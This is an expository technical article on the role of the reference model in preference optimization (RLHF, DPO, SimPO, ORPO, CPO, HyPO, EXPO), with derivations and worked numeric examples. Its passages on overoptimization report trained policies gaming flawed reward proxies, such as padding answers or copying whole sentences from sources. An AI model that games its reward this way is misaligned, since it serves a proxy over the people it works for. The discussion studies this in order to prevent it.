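# Whether Preference Optimization Needs a Reference Model

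## What the reference model is and how it enters preference training

Preference optimization is a late stage in training a language model. The model has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. A person or another model then compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer that was marked better.

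Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, because it assigns a probability to every response it could give to a prompt. Many methods also use a second model, the reference model, and compare the two models' probabilities. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, so the two start out identical. The comparison is meant to limit how far the policy drifts from the reference during training. Some newer methods drop the reference model and others update it during training, so the value of a frozen reference is now an open question.

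### From comparisons to a reward

Comparisons are popular because people are bad at giving absolute scores. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that labellers could not give consistent fine-grained scores, while tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. Their labellers picked the best of four responses instead. Even these choices were noisy. On sentiment and summarization tasks, the researchers themselves agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

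The usual account of how such labels arise is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73 and a gap of 2 about 0.88.

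A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Often it is the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training makes the recorded choices as likely as possible. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for winner, l for loser), the loss is −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ). Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

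### The penalized objective and its solution

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy for the highest average reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became widely known with ChatGPT, maximizes something slightly different:

average reward of the policy's responses − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y | x) is the policy's probability of a response and π_ref(y | x) is the reference's. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy puts probability on responses that the reference would rarely give. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The idea predates RLHF for large models; *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) notes that work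 from 2017 used the same objective under the name "conservative fine-tuning". In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the trainer applies the penalty at each token, using the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, while the reward model's score is usually given once, at the end of the response.

The objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation, it is the sum over all responses of

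π(y) × [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the bracket is the same as −β log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ). The inner denominator is positive but need not sum to 1. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Substituting this back turns the objective into β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π_opt maximizes the objective.

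The optimum is the reference with each response's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward. The formula has the shape of Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior. A response to which the reference gives zero probability therefore stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small.

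Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the unnormalized weights are 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.50, 0.3 × e¹ = 0.82 and 0.2 × e² = 1.48. They sum to Z = 2.79, and dividing each by Z gives the optimal probabilities.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
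| Reference itself | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 1.47 |

Response B's probability hardly changes at β = 1, even though its reward is above the reference's average, because C's probability rises so much. The penalty also lowers the scores of extreme policies. At β = 1, a policy that always answers C gets a reward of 2 minus a penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.61, for a net score of 0.39. The reference policy scores 0.70, and the optimal policy scores log Z = 1.03.

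### How DPO removes the reward model

For real language models nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible response. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by trial and error, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO): the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the policy shifts towards what scored well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoided that loop by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

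r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right depends only on the two models' probabilities. The second term, β log Z(x), is intractable, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so this term cancels. In the three-response example with β = 1, the log ratios of optimum to reference are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is lower than the true reward by log Z = 1.03, so the gaps between consecutive log ratios are exactly 1, the same as the gaps between the true rewards.

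Putting the policy in training in the place of π_opt, and the result into the Bradley-Terry loss, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

The implicit reward is β log(π / π_ref). Training needs only labelled pairs, the policy π and the reference model π_ref, without a separate reward model or sampling from the policy.

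The expression inside σ can be regrouped as β times the policy's log-probability margin between the preferred and the rejected response, minus β times the same margin under the reference. If the labeller preferred C to A, the reference margin is log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, so the reference gives the worse answer a higher probability. The policy starts training with the same margin, so the difference is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. DPO rewards only the change from this starting margin. To match the true reward gap of 2 at β = 1, the policy's margin has to reach 1.08.

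Each gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response y_w and lowers that of the rejected response y_l, with both changes scaled by β and a weight, σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). The reference is frozen, so it affects the step only through this weight and not through its direction. The weight is near 1 when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the preferred one, and it shrinks towards 0 once the policy has separated the pair far beyond the reference's own margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weight could make the model degenerate. However, that experiment removed the entire weight, not just the reference inside it, so it does not show whether the reference was the part that mattered.

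RLHF averages its KL penalty over responses that the policy generates, whereas the DPO loss evaluates the ratio of policy to reference only at the responses in the dataset. DPO's link to the KL penalty comes from its derivation, which assumes that training finds the optimum.

### Why keep the policy close

The main reason for the penalty is that the learned reward is a proxy. A reward model is trained on labels for a limited set of responses, mostly of the kind that some earlier model wrote, and extrapolates to the rest. A policy that maximizes the score will favor responses that the reward model overrates. Zhao gives length as an example. Annotators often prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications, so the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy learns to pad. Rafailov and colleagues give this reason for the penalty and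 add that it preserves variety, since a policy without it may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

For Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task definition. They asked labellers to judge only style, such as how positive a continuation sounded, and relied on closeness to the original model to keep the text coherent and on topic. Preference data rarely covers everything a good answer needs, and the reference supplies much of what is missing. A related worry is that a model will improve on the preference objective but become worse than the SFT model at other things, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the "alignment tax".

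All of this assumes that the starting model is comparatively trustworthy. That is reasonable for fluency and general competence, which pretraining and SFT have already established. The assumption is weaker for behaviour that the SFT model already gets wrong, where staying close to that model offers no protection. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize, they told labellers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The trained models ended up copying whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The KL penalty was applied throughout, but the original model already copied some of the time, so copying more added little to the penalty.

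Overoptimization occurs when a policy optimizes a flawed proxy too far, so that true quality falls while the training objective, or the distance from the reference, keeps growing. In the three-response example, suppose the reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a 2 when its true value is 0.2. Average true quality is 0.34 under the reference. It rises to 0.40 at β = 1, then drops to 0.32 at β = 0.5 and 0.22 at β = 0.25, while the learned reward rises throughout. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found a similar rise and fall in experiments and classes overoptimization as a special case of reward hacking. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the consensus remedy is a "divergence budget", a cap on how far the policy may move from the reference.

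The KL penalty does not account for which rewards are wrong, so it penalizes a given shift in probability equally whether the response that becomes more likely is really better or only scores higher under the reward model. How much the penalty protects against reward errors and how much improvement it blocks are empirical questions.

### What a reference costs, and the alternatives

Using a reference model takes extra memory and computation. Xiao and colleagues count four models in memory at once for classic RLHF and two for DPO, so dropping the reference would leave DPO with one. The DPO loss also needs the reference's log-probability for both responses in every pair, which means extra forward passes through a model of the same size. But if the reference is frozen and the dataset is fixed, those log-probabilities never change, so a trainer can compute them once, store them and unload the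 reference. The stored values can't be reused if either the reference or the data changes during training.

The reference model may also limit how much DPO can improve a model. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that the reference is normally the model DPO is supposed to improve, and that the objective penalizes any departure from it. They also point out that the implicit reward can order a pair correctly when the policy does not. In the pair above, a policy that has moved its margin from −0.92 to −0.42 has the right order according to the implicit reward, yet it is still more likely to answer A than C. In their experiments, after DPO at β = 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's implicit reward ordered 72% of validation pairs correctly, while its own probabilities ordered only 49.5% correctly. Reducing β to 0.005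 raised the second figure to 70%, but by then the model's answers had become worse.

Given these drawbacks, a developer can keep the reference fixed and tune β, remove the reference, or update it during training. SimPO, ORPO and CPO remove it, though Liu and colleagues note that such methods still need some other form of regularization. TR-DPO updates it, which keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself while letting it move further from the SFT model overall.

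The original DPO recipe uses the SFT model as the reference and assumes that this model wrote the responses in the dataset. When the SFT model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a substitute on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the source of the data. Current practice often departs from the original assumption. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the preferred responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. When other models write the responses, staying near the SFT model no longer means staying near the labelled data, which weakens part of the argument for a reference.

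### Offline and online training

Offline training, such as standard DPO, uses a fixed set of responses throughout. In online training, the current policy writes new responses and learns from scores or preferences for them. RLHF with PPO is online, as are versions of DPO that collect new pairs during training.

The scores can also be old or new, and Ziegler and colleagues used "offline" and "online" for this distinction. In both of their set-ups, the policy trained on its own fresh responses. In the offline set-up, the reward model was trained only on labels for the original model's text. In the online set-up, they kept collecting labels on the changing policy's text and retrained the reward model. The two performed about equally well on simple style tasks. For summarization, labellers preferred the online model in roughly two thirds of comparisons, though Ziegler and colleagues caution that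 training runs varied considerably and that some of the advantage on automatic measures might be noise.

The value of a reference model may depend on whether training is online or offline. In online training, the policy's mistakes show up in its own samples, and new labels can correct a reward error after the policy has begun to exploit it. The data therefore does some of what the KL penalty would otherwise have to do. Offline training has no such correction. Its loss also covers only responses in the dataset, so the reference doesn't directly penalize the policy for moving probability to other responses. Offline training thus has a greater need for restraint, but the reference provides it less completely. Results also differ between the two settings. Lambert cites several comparisons in which reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO and its variants, but notes that developers of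 leading models still use the simpler methods extensively. A finding about the reference in one setting may therefore not apply to the other.

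## What changes in the loss when the reference is removed

In the DPO loss, the reference model contributes one number for each labelled pair. Write m for the policy's log-probability margin between the preferred and the rejected response, and m_ref for the reference margin. The loss for the pair is then

loss = −log σ( β(m − m_ref) )

Removing the reference sets m_ref to zero for every pair, which leaves the loss −log σ(βm). Published reference-free methods start from a loss close to this one, and all of them add to it.

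### The reference as a margin for each pair

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z). Since m_ref stays constant during training, the chain rule gives

gradient = −β × σ( β(m_ref − m) ) × [ ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x) ]

The bracketed term in the gradient depends only on the policy, so changing or removing the reference affects only the weight σ(β(m_ref − m)). For a single pair, this changes the size of the update but not its direction. A batch update is a weighted sum of these terms over many pairs, so changing the weights can also change its direction.

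Suppose β = 0.1, a pair has a reference margin of −20, and training has raised the policy margin to −10. The policy still gives the worse answer about 22,000 times the probability of the better one. DPO's weight on the pair is σ(−1) = 0.27, because the policy margin is already well above the reference margin. Removing the reference raises the weight to σ(1) = 0.73, because the policy still ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

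The effect reverses when the reference ranks the pair correctly. If the reference margin is +20 and the policy margin has fallen to +10, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.73 because the policy margin is below the reference margin. The reference-free loss gives it a weight of only 0.27 because the policy margin is still positive.

The two losses also differ at the first step. Under DPO, every pair starts with a weight of one half because the policy and the reference are identical. Without the reference, a pair with a margin of −20 starts at 0.88 and a pair with a margin of +20 starts at 0.12. Removing the reference therefore shifts weight towards the pairs the SFT model orders wrongly.

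Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, showed that a wide range of preference losses produce updates of the same form:

d_w × ∇log π(y_w | x) − d_l × ∇log π(y_l | x)

The loss determines only the two coefficients d_w and d_l, which are equal in DPO. This matters for likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less probable during training. A small step changes the log-probability of the preferred response in proportion to d_w times the squared length of its gradient, minus d_l times the inner product of that gradient with the rejected response's gradient. The inner product is usually positive in fine-tuning. With equal coefficients, the preferred response loses probability whenever the inner product is larger than the squared length. The reference scales both terms by the same factor, so on a single pair it can slow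 this decline but can't prevent it.

### Premature satisfaction

The case with margins of −20 and −10 is an example of what Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. They label a pair pessimistic if the reference gives the rejected response the higher probability. DPO's weight on such a pair starts to shrink as soon as the policy improves on the reference, even if the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. At deployment there is no reference, so only the policy's probabilities matter.

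A better reference reduces the problem but does not remove it. Yuan and colleagues measured reference margins on UltraFeedback, a public set of roughly 60,000 preference pairs scored by GPT-4. About 45% of the pairs were pessimistic even when the reference had already been preference-trained with SimPO.

HyPO corrects for a pessimistic reference by replacing m_ref in the DPO loss with max{0, m_ref}. This treats a pessimistic reference as neutral and leaves the DPO loss unchanged for all other pairs. The resulting weight is always the larger of DPO's weight and the reference-free weight, which is 0.73 in both of the worked cases. In a matched run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the policy's own probabilities ordered 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly with HyPO, compared with 55.9% with DPO. That is a modest gain for a change aimed directly at this measure. The full version of HyPO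 also uses the SimPO-trained reference and a fixed extra margin, which together account for a little under half of its benchmark advantage over DPO.

Whether the satisfaction is premature depends on the goal. Suppose the true reward gap for the pair is 1. The optimum of the KL-penalized objective then has a policy margin of m_ref + 1/β = −20 + 10 = −10, which is the policy's current margin. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers would choose the better answer 73% of the time. Each of those labels pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.27, each of the other 27% pushes it down with a weight of 0.73, and the two effects cancel. The policy is therefore already optimal for this pair under the KL-penalized objective, and a larger margin would overshoot.

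Most datasets, however, have only one label per pair, so they lack the opposing labels that would keep the margin at a fixed value. DPO then keeps increasing the margin in the direction of the recorded label, but at a diminishing rate. Premature satisfaction here slows learning, which matters because training is short.

HyPO also relies more heavily on the labels. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when the reference disagrees with a wrong label, their method may amplify the error compared with DPO. In a real model, the margin of A over B plus that of B over C equals that of A over C. Clipping can break this equality, so HyPO doesn't in general correspond to a KL penalty towards any single distribution.

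### Removal as an entropy bonus

Deleting the reference leaves a loss with a definite objective behind it. Consider maximizing

average reward of the policy's responses + β × H(π)

where H(π), the entropy, is the average of −log π(y) over the policy's own responses. Entropy is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. For one prompt, the objective is the sum over all responses of

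π(y) × [ r(y) − β log π(y) ]

This is the KL-penalized objective with π_ref(y) replaced by 1, and the same steps solve it. Let Z be the sum of exp( r(y)/β ) over all responses, and let π_opt(y) = exp( r(y)/β ) / Z. The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt), so π_opt is the maximum. Taking logarithms gives

r(y) = β log π_opt(y) + β log Z

As in DPO, β log Z cancels between two responses to the same prompt. This leaves σ(βm), and the bare loss is its negative logarithm.

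An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference. With a limit on response length, there are a finite number N of possible responses, and the uniform distribution gives each a probability of 1/N. The KL divergence of the policy from this distribution is log N − H(π). Since log N is constant, penalizing the divergence has the same effect as rewarding entropy.

Liu and colleagues proved that the loss without a reference is equivalent to the entropy objective. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced CPO, had earlier reached this loss by approximating DPO with a uniform reference, partly to save memory.

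In the earlier example, the responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without the reference, the weights at β = 1 are e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.72 and e² = 7.39, which sum to 11.11.

| β | Optimum with the reference (A, B, C) | Optimum without it (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 | 0.25, 0.33, 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
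| 0.25 | 0.00, 0.03, 0.97 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 |

When β is small, the reward dominates and the two optima are nearly the same. As β grows, they separate, because the optimum with the reference approaches the reference model and the optimum without it approaches a probability of one third for each response.

The example makes removing the reference look better than it is, because all three responses are sensible and the reference ranks them backwards. If we add 1,000 strings of random words, each with a reward of 0 and a reference probability of one in a billion, the optimal policy with the reference at β = 1 gives them less than one millionth of the probability in total. Without the reference, it gives them 1,000 / 1,011, or about 99%. Reducing their share to 1% would then require a reward of about −9 for each string, but labellers do not normally compare such strings. A real vocabulary also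 allows vastly more than 1,000 of them.

In practice, reference-free training does not produce policies that give substantial probability to nonsense, so it evidently stops far from the optimum of the entropy objective. The SFT model already gives nonsense very little probability, and the loss contains only the labelled responses, so it does not directly raise the probability of any others.

### Why length becomes a problem

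The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are never above zero, so longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities. In DPO, the reference largely offsets this because the ratio of policy to reference probability starts at 1 for responses of any length.

Suppose a model averages −1 nat per token on two answers of 100 and 200 tokens, so their log-probabilities are −100 and −200. Under DPO, the pair starts with a weight of one half whichever answer the labeller preferred. Without the reference, at β = 0.1, the starting weight is 0.99995 if the longer answer won and 0.00005 if the shorter one won. The gradient then comes almost entirely from pairs in which the longer answer won. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) add in *SimPO* that the model has to inflate the probability of long sequences to rank such pairs correctly, which raises the risk of degenerate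 text.

Liu and colleagues tested the bare loss on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The SFT model's answers averaged 205 tokens. With each method at its best β, answers averaged 359 tokens after DPO (β = 0.01) and 745 after training with the bare loss (β = 100). Liu and colleagues suggest that the bare loss needs the extra entropy from a larger β to avoid degenerating. Another explanation is that at β = 100, a pair's weight falls below 0.0001 once the model favors the preferred answer by just 0.1 nats, so the pair has almost no further effect on training.

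The loss without a reference pushed the probability of the token that ends a response to greater extremes than DPO did, but that probability separated preferred from rejected responses less clearly. Training had changed when the model stopped writing but taught it little about when a good answer should end.

Even DPO only partly corrects for length. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between response length and average log-probability per token under the trained model. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without its length correction, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO.

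Length also complicates the evidence for premature satisfaction, because Yuan and colleagues computed margins from summed log-probabilities. If the 200-token answer is preferred to the 100-token one and both average −1 nat per token under the reference, the reference margin is −100 and the pair counts as pessimistic. Some of the 45% may therefore reflect length rather than an error in the reference's ranking. If the shorter answer's log-probability stayed fixed, the policy would have to raise the longer answer's average from −1 to above −0.5 nats per token to reverse the order.

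### What SimPO, ORPO and CPO put in its place

The three best-known reference-free methods replace the reference term in different ways. In the table, L_w and L_l are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses in tokens, and p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so log p is its average log-probability per token.

| Method | Loss for one pair | In place of the reference |
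|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ( β(m − m_ref) ) | (keeps it) |
| Bare loss | −log σ( βm ) | Nothing |
| SimPO | −log σ( (β/L_w) log π(y_w) − (β/L_l) log π(y_l) − γ ) | Length normalization and a fixed margin γ |
| ORPO | −log p(y_w) − λ log σ( log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l) ) | A supervised term and an odds ratio |
| CPO | −log σ( βm ) − λ log π(y_w) | A supervised term |

**SimPO** divides each log-probability by the length of the response. In the example with 100 and 200 tokens, both averages are −1, so length no longer affects the starting weight. SimPO also subtracts the same margin γ for every pair. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. At β = 2 and γ = 1, a pair's weight falls to one half only when the preferred response leads by 0.5 nats per token, which means its tokens are on average about 1.65 times as probable as those of the rejected response.

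*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) describes γ as a fixed substitute for the adaptive margin that the reference supplies in DPO. It is a cruder one, because γ sets the same target for easy and hard pairs, whereas the reference margin varies with the probabilities the starting model gave the two responses. Meng and colleagues found that as they raised γ, the model ranked a growing share of held-out pairs correctly, but the quality of its answers rose and then fell. Larger values also lowered the likelihood of the preferred responses.

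Unlike removing the reference, length normalization changes the direction of a pair's update, because the coefficients d_w and d_l contain β/L_w and β/L_l and are therefore unequal whenever the lengths differ. Çağatan and Akgün present SimPO as a form of entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, but their exact result covers only the loss without the normalization and the margin, which they stress are practical additions. In ablations by Meng and colleagues, removing the normalization hurt performance more than removing the margin did, and it led the model to produce long, repetitive text.

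**ORPO** (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) combines supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training in one stage, so it needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT model. It was motivated by a flaw in ordinary fine-tuning. When Hong, Lee and Thorne trained a 350-million-parameter model only on preferred responses, the log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose too. SFT teaches the general style of a dialogue, which good and bad answers share, and its loss has no term that lowers the probability of the bad ones.

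The ORPO loss adds a term based on the odds ratio between the preferred and rejected responses. The odds of a response are p / (1 − p), so a response with p = 0.5 has odds of 1 and one with p = 0.25 has odds of 1/3. If the first is the preferred response, the odds ratio is 3 and the pair's weight in the gradient is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. The gradient of each response's log p is also multiplied by 1 / (1 − p), which is 2 for the preferred response and 1.33 for the rejected one. Hong and colleagues write that this factor amplifies the gradient where the likelihood is low, but it grows as p rises.

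The supervised term accounts for most of the update. Hong and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for their 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. With the probabilities just given, the coefficient on raising the preferred response is 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 × 2 = 1.05, and the coefficient on lowering the rejected one is 0.1 × 0.25 × 1.33 = 0.033. The first is about 30 times the second, so ORPO at this setting is close to supervised fine-tuning with a light penalty on rejected answers.

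CPO uses the loss without the reference and adds a supervised term on the preferred response. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that ORPO has the same general structure but also normalizes for length and uses odds. Averaged over the dataset, CPO's extra term equals, up to a constant, the KL divergence from the distribution of preferred responses to the policy. CPO therefore anchors the policy to the preferred responses instead of a reference model, penalizing it for giving them low probability. This anchor is limited by the quality of those responses, whereas a reference model assigns a probability to any response.

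The supervised term makes d_w larger than d_l by λ, which works against likelihood displacement. It can overshoot and raise the probability of both the preferred and rejected responses, as CPO often did in experiments by Chen and colleagues.

CPO has no length correction, perhaps because *Contrastive Preference Optimization* introduced it for machine translation. Each sentence in the training data has three candidate translations. The one with the highest automatic score becomes the preferred response, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. Translations of the same sentence usually have similar lengths, so summing log-probabilities does less harm there. In chat, Meng and colleagues found that CPO's answers were 50% longer on average than SimPO's.

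### What still limits drift

None of these methods measures the policy's distance from the starting model, but other parts of training limit that distance. The policy starts from the SFT model's weights (or the pretrained model's, in ORPO's original form), and a short run of small steps can't move it very far. Yuan and colleagues made one pass over the preference data in their DPO, SimPO and HyPO experiments, with peak learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ or 1 × 10⁻⁶. Their SFT stage used 2 × 10⁻⁵, 20 to 40 times higher.

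Meng and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the starting model on held-out preferred responses and found that it stayed fairly small under SimPO. They credit the small learning rate, preference data that covers many domains, and the tendency of large models to learn new data without forgetting what they knew. A larger β reduced the divergence, though less sharply than in DPO. They caution that without explicit regularization, SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model degenerates.

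These limits depend on the data and on the length and speed of training. Training for longer or at a higher rate weakens them. They may also not hold in online training, where Çağatan and Akgün found that an entropy bonus did not reliably prevent overoptimization.

DPO needs such limits too. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, point out that when each prompt has two responses and a single label, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss doesn't depend on the reference. The loss approaches zero only as m − m_ref grows without limit, and the policy that achieves this puts all its probability on the preferred response, whatever the values of m_ref and β. A finite optimum that depends on the reference exists only if the labels for a pair sometimes disagree. Hu and colleagues attribute the reference's visible influence in real runs to implicit constraints, such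 as early stopping. With one label per pair, the reference affects how quickly each pair's weight declines, and how much of that effect remains depends on when training stops.

### Should the learned policy depend on the reference?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the reference distorts what DPO learns even in theory. Hu and colleagues consider a reference that is ideal on some prompts and poor on others. They prove, under mild assumptions, that if minimizing a DPO-type loss improves the policy on the prompts where the reference is poor, it must also make the policy less than ideal on the others.

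Hu and colleagues define the ideal policy as the one whose probabilities match the labellers' preferences. If people choose C over B 73% of the time, the policy gives C 73% of the probability that the two share. In the three-response example, where A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the ideal probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the reference already has these probabilities, DPO at β = 1 counts the preferences twice, once in the reference and once in the labels. It still multiplies each probability by the exponential of the response's reward, which raises C from 0.67 to 0.87.

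This objection depends on the goal, since the move to 0.87 is desirable for raising average reward but not for making the model's answers reflect the spread of human opinion. The KL-penalized objective was not designed for the second goal, so the theorem identifies a mismatch with a different standard rather than an error in DPO's derivation.

Hu and colleagues' method, EXPO, moves the reference out of the comparison and into a separate term. In one version, the supervised part of the loss equals the bare loss at β = 1, whose optimum is the policy that matches the labellers' preferences. The separate term penalizes the KL divergence from the reference to the policy, using responses sampled from the reference. When the reference is already ideal, both terms have the same minimum, so neither pulls the policy away from it. In a test with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3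 and 0.1, EXPO with a small penalty came close to those values, while DPO put almost all the probability on the first response. EXPO is thus an argument against where DPO's loss places the reference, though it still uses one.

Li, Lan and Qi (2025), in *InSPO*, make the more sweeping claim that an optimal policy should not change with the reference at all. They start from an objective in which the policy's response competes against one drawn from the reference, so the best policy can depend on the reference. Suppose labellers usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The best response is then A if the reference mostly writes B, but B if it mostly writes C. Li and colleagues prove that this dependence disappears if the policy is given the competing response before it answers, because it can then choose the best reply to each one.

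The proof supports reference-free training less than the claim suggests. It concerns an objective without a KL penalty. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy under that objective is already independent of the reference, because it always gives the response with the highest reward. The KL penalty is meant to prevent this extreme behaviour when the reward contains errors. The loss that Li and colleagues actually train with also retains both β and the reference's probabilities, so it still depends on the reference even though their ideal policy does not. At deployment, the model also has to answer without seeing a competing response.

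The argument for keeping a reference is that preference labels fix only the relative probabilities of the responses people compared, not how much probability goes to everything else. With 1,000 nonsense strings and no reference, the optimal policy put 99% of its probability on the nonsense. Rafailov and colleagues justify the KL constraint partly for this reason. Zhao calls the reference term essential because it lets DPO learn how the policy should deviate from the starting model. If the reference already favours the better answer, training does not have to create that preference.

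The arguments for keeping a reference are strongest for responses without labels and weakest where labels are plentiful and reliable. If many people have compared two answers, there is little reason to let the starting model's probabilities for them affect the result. If there is only one noisy label and the starting model gives the rejected answer a higher probability, that is some evidence that the label is wrong, and HyPO discards it. DPO uses the reference only on the labelled pairs, where the case for it is weaker, and relies on the starting weights and a short training run to keep the policy close to the reference on other responses. EXPO's separate penalty does apply to unlabelled responses. If a policy ordered every labelled pair correctly but moved 99% of its probability to nonsense, that penalty would increase by about 4.6 nats times its coefficient.

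## What theory says about a fixed reference when preference data is limited

The DPO loss compares the policy with the reference only at the labelled responses, so its KL term is weaker than the derivation suggests. Several papers have worked out how much weaker it is.

### Different policies with the same loss

The loss for a pair of responses depends on the policy only through the margin m, the difference between their log-probabilities. If the policy halves the probability of both responses, neither m nor the loss changes. The freed probability can go to any response outside the dataset.

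*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the DPO paper, puts this in terms of linear algebra. It treats log π − log π_ref as one long vector, with a coordinate for every combination of prompt and response. Each labelled pair becomes a row of a matrix Q, with +1 at the preferred response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying Q by the vector gives m − m_ref for each pair, which is all the loss uses. Q maps every vector in its null space to zero, so adding one of these vectors to log π doesn't change the loss. The null space is large because Q has vastly more columns than rows.

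The changed policy's probabilities must still sum to 1. One way to ensure this is to lower all the labelled responses to a prompt by the same amount, which is always a null-space direction, and then raise an unlabelled response until the total is 1 again. The unlabelled response has a zero in every row of Q, so raising it does not change the loss.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt, three responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other y₂ to y₁. If the reference gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, any policy that also does so minimizes the DPO loss. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) therefore fit the data equally well. (The second is a limiting case, but (0.005, 0.005, 0.99) gives exactly the same loss as the first.) Their KL divergences from a uniform reference differ, at 0.41 nats for the first policy and 1.10 for the second. If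 the reference instead gave y₃ a probability of one in a billion, the KL divergence of the second policy would be 20.7 nats, but its DPO loss would not change.

Even consistent labels don't determine how much probability the policy gives to unlabeled responses. With a single label preferring y₁ to y₂, the loss approaches zero as the ratio of y₂'s probability to y₁'s approaches zero. If there is a third response, y₃, the probabilities (0.01, 0, 0.99) for (y₁, y₂, y₃) achieve this as well as (1, 0, 0). Minimizing the loss forces all the probability onto y₁ only if y₁ and y₂ are the only possible responses.

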